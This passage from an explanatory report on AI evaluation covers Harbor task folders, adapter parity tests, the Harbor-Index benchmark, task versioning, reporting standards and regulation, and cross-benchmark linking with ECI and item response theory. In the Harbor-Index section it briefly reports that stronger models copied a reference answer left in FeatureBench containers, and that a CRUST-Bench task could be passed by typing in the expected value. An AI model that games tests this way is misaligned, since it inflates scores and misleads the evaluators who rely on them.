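user = "root"

[environment]
cpus = 1
memory_mb = 2048
storage_mb = 10240
allow_internet = false
```

The agent has half an hour, one processor, about 2 gigabytes of memory and no internet access. The scoring program, or verifier, has two minutes. It runs as "root", the computer's administrator account, while the agent uses an ordinary one, so the task's developer can prevent the agent from accessing some files.

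The environment folder usually contains a Dockerfile, a set of instructions for building a container, which is an isolated space with its own files and software. Here, the Dockerfile would install Python and copy in the faulty program.

The tests folder contains the scoring script, test.sh, which runs the repaired program on sample dates and writes 1 for success or 0 for failure to a file. It can also write several numbers, such as accuracy and running time. Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench* explains that in the old format, the code that computed scores from test results was part of Terminal-Bench's own software, so nobody could score a task without it. Developers also sometimes copied the tests into the agent's container by accident. Harbor keeps the tests in a separate folder and copies them into the container when it runs the task.

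The optional solution folder holds a reference solution, which Harbor can run in place of an agent to see whether it passes the tests. If it fails, something is broken. Even if it passes, the tests might still reject other correct answers or accept wrong ones.

According to Harbor's *Overview*, the tasks do not depend on Harbor's software, so other programs can run them. Meridian Labs' *Task Format* describes the same task folder for Inspect Harbor, which links the format to Inspect.

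### Adapters and the parity test

An adapter is a program that reads an existing benchmark and writes a Harbor folder for each of its tasks. Harbor's *Adapters (Human Guide)* requires every reference solution to pass before the contributor continues. If the original benchmark has no reference solutions, the contributor usually has to write them, with help from AI. Contributors may leave out tasks they can't repair if they document the omission.

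The contributor must then show parity, which means that the translated benchmark measures the same thing as the original. They run the same agent and model on both versions with the same prompts and settings, preferably at least three times each. Harbor's *Adapters (Agent Guide)*, a specification for AI agents that write adapters, defines a match as two sets of scores whose ranges, from lowest to highest, overlap.

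This rule takes no account of the size of the gap, as two invented adapters show:

| | Original benchmark | Harbor version | Gap between averages | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter A | 40%, 44%, 48% | 48%, 52%, 56% | 8 points | Yes |
| Adapter B | 44.0%, 44.2%, 44.4% | 44.5%, 44.6%, 44.7% | 0.4 points | No |

Even a perfect adapter can fail by chance. There are 20 ways to divide six different scores into two groups of three, and in two of them every score in one group is higher than every score in the other. A perfect adapter would therefore fail about 10% of the time. With five runs on each side, the failure rate falls to 2 in 252, or less than 1%. But extra runs also widen the ranges, so a faulty adapter is more likely to pass.

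Under Harbor's instructions, when the ranges don't overlap, the contributor reads the agents' logs and lists the tasks that only one side solved. A roughly even split suggests chance, while a lopsided one suggests a mistake in the translation, such as missing software or a changed instruction.

Parity tests can be very weak when tasks take a lot of computing. In *RExBench*, Edwards reports three runs of each task on each side for two tasks in which an agent extends published AI research. On one task, the agent succeeded in all three Harbor runs and two of the three original runs. The ranges overlap, so this counts as a match. But if the agent's true success rate were 100% in Harbor and 50% in the original, the ranges would still overlap 87.5% of the time, because one success in the three original runs is enough for an overlap. More runs would show whether the success rates differ, but this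 task needs a powerful GPU, and even the reference solution takes about two and a half hours to run.

Some adapters change a benchmark on purpose. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions that models originally answered from the prompt alone. Harbor's version lets agents use tools and write files, so their scores aren't comparable with those from the original test.

### From 6,627 tasks to 82

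Shi and colleagues used the adapters to test eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. Each model tried every task three times in each of two scaffolds, for a total of 318,096 attempts. The attempts used 226 billion tokens and cost more than $300,000 in computing, or about 710,000 tokens and a dollar each.

Few evaluators could afford this for every new model, so the team distilled the collection into a benchmark called Harbor-Index:

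| Stage | Tasks left |
|---|---|
| All tasks in the large run | 6,627 |
| Three leading models succeeded in at most 6 of 18 attempts | 1,311 |
| An AI auditor found the task fair and genuinely difficult | 307 |
| Human reviewers chose the best and most varied | 100 |
| Reviewers repaired faulty tasks and dropped the rest | 82 |

The 82 tasks come from 29 benchmarks. Testing GPT-5.5 on them in OpenAI's Codex scaffold costs about $178.

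A task can have all the right files in the right folders and still be broken. Harbor reports that about a third of the hardest candidate tasks were broken. In a task from SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, the tests required particular wording in log messages that was not in the instruction. In one from CRUST-Bench, an agent could pass by typing in the expected value without calculating it. Some FeatureBench tasks had a copy of the reference answer in the agent's container, and stronger models copied it.

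The adapters had faults too. GAIA2 tests agents in a simulated world where events happen while the agents work. In all four GAIA2 tasks that reached human reviewers, the adapter never triggered the events the scoring program was waiting for, so every attempt ran out of time. Shi and colleagues describe three levels of review for each adapter, but this fault apparently passed all three. Everyone who uses a shared adapter is affected by its faults and benefits from any fix.

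None of the nine models tested on Harbor-Index solved more than 30% of the tasks. The scores are low partly because the team kept only tasks that earlier leading models usually failed. This also makes some comparisons unfair. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the three models used to filter the tasks, so tasks it had already failed were more likely to be kept, while the open models played no part in the selection.

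Shi and colleagues report a best result of 28.0%, from GPT-5.5 in Codex, while Harbor's announcement lists it as 25.6%. The difference is only two tasks (23 against 21), which could be due to chance or to later corrections. But both figures are for version 1.0 of the benchmark, so a reader can't tell from the version number alone which one to use.

### When a test changes

Developers often have to change a task after people have started using it, because they find a mistake or a file disappears from the internet. METR's *How to create a new task* advises developers not to make meaningful changes to a task they have shared, and to create a new task instead. Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 200 tasks for Inspect, lets developers change a task but has them update its version number.

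Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* sets out the scheme. A version has a number and a letter, such as 1-C. The number goes up when a change could affect scores, such as new questions, a different prompt or a correction to the scoring. The letter moves on when a change affects only how people run the task:

| Change | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a scoring mistake | 1-C | 2-C |
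| Rename an option from max_toks to max_tokens | 1-C | 1-D |
| Do both | 1-C | 2-D |

The letter never goes back to A, even when the number rises. Inspect Evals adopted this scheme on 18 February 2026, and earlier tasks had versions such as "2.0.1".

Inspect Evals explains the versioning scheme with MLE-bench, which tests agents on machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. Version 3-A, dated 19 February 2026, dropped a whale-identification competition because it was no longer available. A week later, version 4-B raised the time limit to six minutes per item and let users set the processors and memory. The version number rose because agents may do better with more time.

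Suppose an evaluator tests GPT-4o on version 3, updates the software and tests GPT-5 on version 4. If GPT-5 scores higher, the longer time limit could explain some or all of the difference. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* offers two remedies. The evaluator can rerun GPT-4o on the new version, or install the old version and run GPT-5 on that. The scores below show the share of competitions for which the model produced a valid entry. They are illustrative and are not real measurements of the two models:

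| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different versions | 90.9% (version 3) | 95.5% (version 4) | 4.6 points |
| Rerun the old model | 92.0% (version 4) | 95.5% (version 4) | 3.5 points |
| Freeze the old version | 90.9% (version 3) | 94.0% (version 3) | 3.1 points |

The standard errors in the example are 4 to 7 points, so none of these gaps would show that GPT-5 is better. Matching the versions removes one explanation for a gap, but the evaluator still has to rule out chance.

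After a test is updated, an evaluator who wants to compare a new model with ten old ones can either rerun the old models on the updated version or freeze the test and run the new model on the old version. Rerunning the old models takes ten extra runs. Freezing the test avoids these, and it also works when a company has withdrawn an old model and nobody can rerun it. However, the old version still has any mistakes that the update fixed, and a time limit that suited older models may be too short for newer ones.

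The scheme also relies on people noticing that a change matters. When the pandas update gave HELM different questions, nobody had edited the test, so a developer would have had no obvious reason to raise its version number.

### What the same files leave open

Two logs can have the same task version number but use different scoring rules. UK AISI's *Task Configuration* explains that users can replace a task's scoring method, its procedure for getting an answer and the model's temperature without editing the task. Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* is therefore too strong when it states that if two logs have the same version number, "their results are comparable."

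Harbor's files leave similar gaps:

| Part of the test | What the files set | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The wording of the task | What the scaffold adds to it |
| Software | The recipe for the container | Versions of programs that the recipe doesn't specify |
| Computer | Processors, memory and storage | The speed of the machine and how strictly it enforces the limits |
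| Internet | Whether the agent may use it | What the agent finds there that day |
| Time | The number of seconds | How quickly the provider runs the model |
| Model | Nothing | The model version, temperature and reasoning effort |

The sample recipe in Harbor's adapter guide installs the program git without naming a version, so a container built next year could contain a newer one. If an evaluator doesn't choose a reasoning setting, each agent uses its own default, according to Harbor's *Core Concepts*.

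As on Terminal-Bench, a shared time limit can hold back some models more than others. For Harbor-Index, the team first gave leading models 24 hours per task, then usually set the limit at 1.2 to 1.5 times the fastest model's time. A model that needed 35 minutes would therefore fail a task that the fastest model finished in 20. The open models ran out of time on 31% to 46% of tasks, compared with about 11% for GPT-5.5 and Gemini. The open models took about as many steps, but each step took longer, possibly in part because of the companies that ran them.

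The scaffold also affects which tasks a model can do. Terminus-2 handles only text, so an agent using it can't look at a picture. Models solved some tasks in only one of their two scaffolds. When those tasks depended on an image, Terminus-2 succeeded once and the other scaffold 12 times. On the rest of these tasks, the split was almost even, at 39 to 37.

Similar totals can hide these differences. On about 80 Harbor-Index tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 20 in Codex and 17 in Terminus-2, a gap that chance could easily explain. But although the task files were identical, it solved only 11 tasks in both, with nine solved only in Codex and six only in Terminus-2.

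## What must a report of an AI evaluation disclose, and who requires it?

A schema such as Every Eval Ever has separate fields for the temperature and the score, which lets software read them. Readers also need explanations that don't fit in such fields. If a company announces that its new model scored 59% on a test of laboratory knowledge, readers may want to know why the company chose that test, how well experts do on it, and what score would have worried the company. A reporting standard lists what an evaluator should explain, often in prose.

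Medicine has both data standards and reporting guidelines. CDISC's standards, which include SDTM, cover the tables that sponsors send to regulators, while the CONSORT guidelines cover what researchers should tell readers when they publish a trial. Nobody can pool patients' records from a journal article, and a doctor would learn little about a trial's findings from SDTM tables.

### Four ways to describe a test

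*BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard form for describing a benchmark, separately from any model's results on it. The form has 30 fields, including the benchmark's purpose, the source of its questions and how to interpret the scores. The paper's card for BBQ, a test of social bias with 58,492 items, states that the test covers only certain kinds of bias and only US English. A good score therefore reveals little about how a model treats people in other countries.

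To test the form, the team used software to write cards from published benchmark papers and asked the benchmarks' developers to check them. They also matched more than 130 benchmarks to lists of AI risks and found many tests for bias but few for effects on jobs.

*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) pays more attention to reliability. This paper from Meta provides a form with 27 questions, some compulsory and some optional. If a model marks the answers, for example, the test's developer should name that model and report how often it agrees with people. The paper's factsheet for MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 compares chatbots' answers, reports 80% agreement with human preferences and warns of GPT-4's bias towards certain styles.

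The same factsheet appears to contain a mistake. It lists MT-Bench as having 80 questions but describes its design as a continuous arena with periodic updates, which fits a related project, Chatbot Arena. Validation software could not easily detect this, because each entry is a reasonable answer to its own question.

AI companies often publish a model report, also called a system card, with a major new model. Many of these reports cover tests of whether the model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting such tests, developed after consulting 23 experts. Under these criteria, a company should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, give a sample question, describe any notable disagreement over what the results mean, and say how long its staff had to interpret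 them before the model's release.

STREAM covers only how a test is reported, so a company could meet every criterion by honestly describing a poor test. Companies may leave out details that could help a criminal, as long as they show those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from it.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents software that assembles a description of each score from existing records, so evaluators don't have to fill in another form.

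| Standard | What it describes | Examples of what readers should learn | Who supplies the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchmarkCards (30 fields) | A benchmark | Purpose, source of the data, unsuitable uses, licence | The benchmark's developers, or software working from their papers |
| Eval Factsheets (27 questions) | A method of testing | Who or what marks the answers, how stable the scores are, known weaknesses | The test's developers |
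| STREAM (28 criteria) | A company's chemical and biological tests of one model | Model version, sample question, number of runs, experts' scores | The company |
| Evaluation Cards (28 fields) | A published score, with its benchmark and model | Settings, who ran the test, whether other reports agree | Software, from existing records |

### How three companies' reports scored

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM, which they had helped to write, to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before STREAM did, so the companies could not have followed it. Two of the researchers separately graded most of the tests, and the third helped settle disagreements. The companies could object before the grades became final.

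The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests, and 8 of 22 for another. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. Between them, the reports at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria. (The total is apparently 23 rather than 28 because some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic marking.) Each company could therefore improve its report by adding details that the others disclosed. But none of the reports gave a sample question, fully described how the testers tried to get the model's best performance, or stated what results would have overturned the company's conclusions.

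One omission concealed a difference between two models. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, in which the model troubleshoots laboratory procedures. OpenAI stated that it had asked for a single correct answer to each question, but it did not explain that this might make the test too easy to separate the two models. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A schema would have accepted both scores of 59%, since they were accurate.

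The Gemini report compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison was uneven because the experts had taken the harder version of the test.

### How software builds an Evaluation Card

Reuel and colleagues began with 748 papers and kept 52, from which two reviewers extracted 730 recommendations. They grouped these by the stage of an evaluation, from its design to its publication. They also interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff to learn which facts these groups needed most. They report 10 interviews in the abstract but 12 in the main text.

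The software takes details of each run from Every Eval Ever, details of each model from public catalogues, and details of each benchmark from cards written by a language model. It then matches different names for the same thing, so "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" count as one model. This reduces the problem of duplicate names in Every Eval Ever, but it could also hide a real difference, because "gpt-4-0613" is one dated version.

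Each score also gets a precise description of what it measures. A claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH", for instance, leads back to its accuracy on the advanced part of a benchmark called MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The software then calculates four signals:

| Signal | What the software checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record includes the temperature and maximum output length and, for agents, the harness, the plan and the limits | A repeat may need other details, such as the hardware |
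| Completeness | How many of the 28 fields have an entry | A poor explanation still counts as an entry |
| Provenance | Whether the model's developer or an outsider reported the score, and which risks the benchmark involves | Evaluators describe their own relationship to the developer |
| Comparability | Whether reports of the same result differ by more than 5%, and whether their settings differ | The threshold ignores chance |

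The cards list missing fields by name for researchers and describe them in plain sentences for policymakers, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." They have no grades or pass marks. EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* explains that the project never estimates a missing value and treats each empty field as "a claim not made".

### Which facts were missing

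The June 2026 paper applied this system to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results (101,955 in the main text). Of the 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a way of scoring, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one of the facts in the reproducibility check. The temperature was missing from 93.9% of the combinations and the maximum output length from 95.6%. Every combination that involved an agent lacked the plan and the limits.

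Developers' records were less complete than outsiders'. Both groups had reported scores for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. On average, the outsiders' records for these pairs had 16.6% of the basic reproducibility fields filled in, and the developers' had 0.0%. Some developers may have published their settings where the software or the volunteers who copied the scores did not look, so an empty field doesn't prove that the company kept the setting secret.

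The median benchmark had 10.7% of its fields filled in, equivalent to three out of 28. This figure should also be read with caution, because the team had a benchmark card for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. For the other two-thirds, most of the descriptive fields had no source, however thorough the benchmark's original paper was.

For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same measurement, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than 5%. Some of these differences may be due to chance. CORE-Bench Hard has 45 tasks, so solving three more raises a score by 6.7 points. On a test with 10,000 questions, a 4-point gap would be far too large to be due to chance, but the software would not flag it.

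Outside checks were rarest for agent benchmarks, where developers were the only source for 15.1% of results, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks. Agent scores also depend more than other scores on the scaffold and the time limit.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on the developers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties: evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. Article 55 of the Act requires evaluations to follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but does not specify any.

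A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 fills in some of the detail. According to CSET, regulators will assume that companies following the code comply with the Act, while other companies must prove it some other way. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the European Commission could enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, for example by demanding information or recalling a model.

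The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the code requires a company that signs to give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. The report must include the relevant evaluation results and explain how the company ran and scored the tests, how it tried to get the model's best performance, and, where applicable, how the scores compare with people's. It must also include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. These examples would supply the sample questions that all three reports from 2025 lacked, but they go to the AI Office, and the public may not see them.

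The code also covers the quality of the tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that evaluations must be reproducible and must have internal validity (the result does not come from a flaw in the test) and external validity (the result holds outside the test). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises another duty, to use methods that "minimize under-elicitation", or the risk of underestimating what a model can do. The methods must match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model.

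### Guidance in the United States and Canada

NIST published three relevant drafts in 2026, all voluntary. The first, from January, covers how to run benchmark tests and report the results. Another, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), from August, helps organisations design assessments for their own needs, which may make results harder to compare across organisations.

The third draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), comes closest to a data standard. It advises organisations to "provide both machine-readable and human-readable" descriptions of their models and datasets. But a machine-readable file may put ordinary text under a broad heading such as "evaluation results", so a program could find the right paragraph in every company's file and still be unable to extract the scores.

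NIST plans to submit the final version to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards. If INCITS/AI proposes the draft and its international counterpart accepts it, the draft will enter the standards process of the international bodies ISO and IEC. Any resulting standard will still be voluntary, and the requirements that the draft marks with "shall" apply only to organisations that claim to conform to it.

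California went further than NIST in 2025, when it passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, but does not set a data format for the summaries.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada contributed *What information should AI evaluators share?* to the International Network's advice. The paper proposes that evaluators disclose at least a test's purpose and method, the model and its settings, the limitations and uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest. It also recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations, and warns that if two models' intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to think one is better. A paired comparison could still find a clear difference between them.

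### No equivalent of the FDA's rule

None of these measures requires developers to submit machine-readable results or the score on every item. The FDA requires companies to submit tables with a row for each observation, which its reviewers can reanalyse. The closest requirement in AI is the European duty to supply samples. Five examples from a benchmark of 500 tasks cover 1% of it. A reader might spot a badly worded question in them, but couldn't use them to recalculate the score or pool them with another company's results.

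The International Network advises evaluators to keep complete logs, including those of any model that marks the answers. It also advises them to record the model version, the provider, the exact revision of the code and the purpose of each run, so that nobody mistakes a trial run for the final one. The advice does not oblige anyone to publish these records.

### Adoption without a mandate

Hugging Face, whose website hosts many open models and datasets, has given developers a practical reason to use a common format. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) describes a feature that collects scores from across the site on a benchmark's page. The benchmark's developers add a file called eval.yaml, based on Inspect's format, that specifies how to run the test. A model's scores go in a separate file on the model's page, and the website copies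 them to the benchmark's ranking.

According to Hugging Face's *Community Evals*, anyone can submit a score for any model on the site, with a link to a paper or an Inspect log as the source. The score appears with a "community" label without the developers' approval, but the model's developers can close the submission and hide the result. The site keeps a history of changes, but readers who look only at the ranking could get too favourable a picture if developers hide their worst scores.

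The label "verified" can mislead because it has more than one meaning. Hugging Face marks a score "verified" if the test ran on its own computing service with Inspect. The EvalEval Coalition gives a "verified" checkmark to results that an organisation submits through its own Hugging Face account. That checkmark only confirms who submitted the result, so a company could earn it for a score that nobody else has checked.

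Inspect is becoming a common choice, though no rule requires it. The International Network suggests Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot as ways to avoid programming mistakes and make tests easier to repeat. METR is also adopting Inspect. Evaluators who use the same harness get the same log format without studying a standard.

The reporting forms are less useful to the people who fill them in. Reuel and colleagues observe that evaluators have not widely adopted this kind of documentation in the past. Their own system has a field for a link to a preregistration, a plan that researchers publish before they run a test, but the field was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

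### Should standards come early or late?

The case for acting soon is that evaluators are already losing information. If a company doesn't record its settings and later withdraws the model, nobody can repeat the test. McCaslin and colleagues add that several teams often prepare a model report under intense time pressure, so an agreed list would save them work and prevent mistakes. According to Amironesei and Dunietz, many people in industry told NIST that standard documents would take less time and expertise to write and read.

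Others worry that early rules would lock in poor methods. The Canadian guidance warns that overly rigid approaches could encourage gaming or limit innovation. NIST left complete AI systems, such as a model together with its filters, out of its documentation draft because it considers practice there less mature. If a regulator had made the single-answer version of the virology test compulsory in early 2025, companies might still be using a test on which o1 and o3 looked equally capable.

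But that example is a reason only to delay standardizing the method. A rule requiring companies to state which version of the test they used and how it differed from others would have helped readers in 2025 and left SecureBio free to improve it. McCaslin and colleagues take this approach. They call their standard version 1 and intend to revise it as evaluation practice develops.

The EU's phrase "state of the art" also allows companies to adopt better methods, but this can make their scores impossible to compare. For example, a company could test one model in 2026 and its successor in 2027 by different methods and comply both times.

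Lists of facts to disclose can go out of date too. The basic reproducibility check in the Evaluation Cards paper covers the temperature and the maximum output length. The project's website now lists more settings for developers to report, including the reasoning budget, how the model handles long contexts and the number of attempts. A developer who had recorded only the original two would have to search old files for the others. A complete log would probably contain most of them, so requiring logs would be useful even before evaluators agree on which settings to report.

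## Can AI results be compared without a common standard?

Epoch AI ranks 264 models on a single scale, using scores from its own tests, public leaderboards and developers' reports. If the ranking is sound, statistical methods can provide much of what a common standard would. Others would prefer to have one evaluator rerun every test, or to have all evaluators share their results on each test item.

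### Linking tests through the models they share

The scale is called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* because most benchmarks become too easy within months or years, so no single test can track progress for long. Most models have taken only a few of the tests. The paper had 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of the possible pairings of its 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

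Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version. It estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes as capability moves above or below that point. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

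Epoch AI estimates all these values together by finding the ones that best fit the known scores. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models are meaningful.

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks in the index. Epoch AI runs 13 of them itself, takes the scores for 32 from outside leaderboards, and relies on developers' reports for 14. It converts the scores before combining them. On a test with four possible answers per question, for instance, guessing earns 25%, so a score of 25% becomes 0% and 62.5% becomes 50%. Like the statin project, Epoch AI harmonises results after the fact, but it works with one number per test.

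### Why the tests need to overlap

Suppose model A scores 80% on test 1 and model B scores 50% on test 2, and both tests have a slope of 0.1. The formula puts A 13.9 points above the difficulty of test 1, and B exactly at the difficulty of test 2. If the tests are equally hard, A is the better model. If test 2 is 30 points harder, B is better by about 16 points. Even with a perfect log of both runs, nobody can tell from these scores which model is better.

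A third model that has taken both tests can settle it:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | – |
| Model B | – | 50% |
| Model C | 80% | 20% |

C matched A on test 1 and scored lower than B on test 2, so B seems to be the best of the three. In the formula, test 2 is 27.7 points harder than test 1, and B leads A by 13.9 points.

Suppose C had taken test 2 in a scaffold that suited it unusually well, and had scored 60% instead of 20%. Test 2 would then seem only 9.8 points harder than test 1, and A would lead B by 4.1 points. A change in C's scaffold would have reversed the order of A and B.

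If nine more models had taken both tests and scored like the original C, one inflated score would matter much less, and B would still lead by roughly 12 points. But the extra models wouldn't help if evaluators had used the favourable scaffold for all of them and not for B.

Ho and colleagues reduce this problem by leaving out systems with scaffolds built for one benchmark, but they acknowledge that outside sources generally don't use the same scaffold for every model. Epoch AI also keeps each model's highest score across settings such as reasoning effort, because it wants to measure the best a model can do. This favours models with more results to choose from. If four settings are equally good and each score has an independent chance error of about 3 points, the highest of the four scores will be about 3 points too high on average.

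Two versions of the same index may not be comparable if their data overlap too little. Anthropic used its own version of ECI to assess Claude Mythos Preview. *Epoch AI*, a page of notes about the organisation, reports that Anthropic's version adds many internal benchmarks with few links to the public data, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Anthropic (2026) revised the index's name in its report on the model a day after publication to distinguish the two versions.

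### What a single scale leaves out

The index assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Some evidence supports this. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks ranked the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. But part of that agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Almost any benchmark will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019, so a high correlation doesn't show that two benchmarks agree about this year's leading models.

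Ho and colleagues found clear exceptions to the formula. Claude models did better than it predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. A model's overall rank could therefore mislead someone choosing one to write software.

Another weakness is the use of whole-benchmark scores. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering them separately makes its questions count about twice as much, although no model has answered anything new. Ho and colleagues used overall scores because item-level results were not available for many benchmarks, and they suggest using individual questions in a future version.

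### Item response theory

A statistical method for individual questions already exists. Educational testers developed item response theory (IRT) to compare students who had taken different exams, and ECI borrows its formula. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives the probability that a model answers a question correctly:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, and a 27% chance on a question of difficulty 2. Other versions give each question its own slope. *Position* (2025), a paper on what evaluators mean by capability, points out that two models with the same accuracy can then receive different ability estimates, because some questions count for more.

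Batzner and colleagues used the Rasch model to demonstrate what their common format makes possible. They took the "correct" or "incorrect" mark on each item from three sets of records:

| Test | Items | Models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 69 |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 55 |
| Wordle Arena | 63 | 46 |

They concluded that Wordle Arena's items were generally harder, and that GPQA Diamond might soon become too easy to be useful. But they fitted a separate Rasch model to each test, which weakens the comparison. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves a Rasch model's predictions unchanged, so its zero point is arbitrary. Comparing two separate fits therefore requires a common reference, such as AI models tested on both. Otherwise, Wordle Arena might look harder only because weaker AI models were tested on it.

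The conclusion may still be right, but Epoch AI linked results that arrived in different formats, and this analysis did not link the tests even though it had a common format.

IRT also works less well when few models have taken a test. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of fitting it under 18,000 simulated conditions. The older methods could become impractical for large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or their abilities were unevenly spread. Batzner and colleagues used variational inference, one of the four methods, with 46 to 69 models per test.

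Epoch AI refits its whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues propose avoiding this by keeping the estimates for earlier questions fixed and using some of those questions as anchors for each new benchmark. But *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) explains that anchors estimate a model's ability poorly if it lies outside the range of the models used to choose them. The newest models are the most likely to fall outside that range.

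### Can readers trust developers' own scores?

Linking also depends on the scores being accurate. Epoch AI checked this for GPQA Diamond by comparing published scores with its own for one leading model from each of eight developers:

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Gap (points) | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
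| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Seven of the published scores came from the developers. The eighth, for Mistral Large, came from an outside evaluator whose result the company endorsed. None of the gaps was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare.

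The test could only have caught large exaggerations. A gap counts as significant if it is at least about twice the standard error, so OpenAI could have overstated GPT-5's score by 4 points without failing the test. Averaging the gaps gives a tighter limit. The seven developers' scores were on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's, with a standard error of about 1 point if the errors are independent. That is compatible with anything from no exaggeration to about 3 points. Both sides used the same questions, so comparing their answers question by question could probably narrow this range.

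These eight models also don't represent all the others. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%, with a margin of 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the difference to the test settings, but can't identify which ones because evaluators often don't publish their prompt and temperature.

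Accurate scores can also mislead if a developer publishes only the flattering ones. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported results that made its model V4 Pro look about as capable as leading US models released two months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reproduced DeepSeek's score on the GPQA Diamond benchmark. But CAISI found that V4 Pro was about eight months behind on a set of tests it had chosen in advance.

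### One evaluator for everything

CAISI's study shows the appeal of having a single evaluator rerun the tests. It gave each model the same scaffold and computing budget on each agent test, so differences in those conditions can't explain a gap in scores. V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost the same on GPQA Diamond, at 90% and 91%, but 44% and 60% on PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI wrote.

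CAISI then combined its results using item response theory (IRT). On its scale, each 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus's odds of solving any given task were about three times V4 Pro's. CAISI could combine the results without a shared standard because it had the item-level results from its own runs.

Other people have to trust CAISI's choices, because they can't inspect PortBench's tasks and a different set of tests might show a smaller or larger gap. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its scaffold, instructions and budgets.

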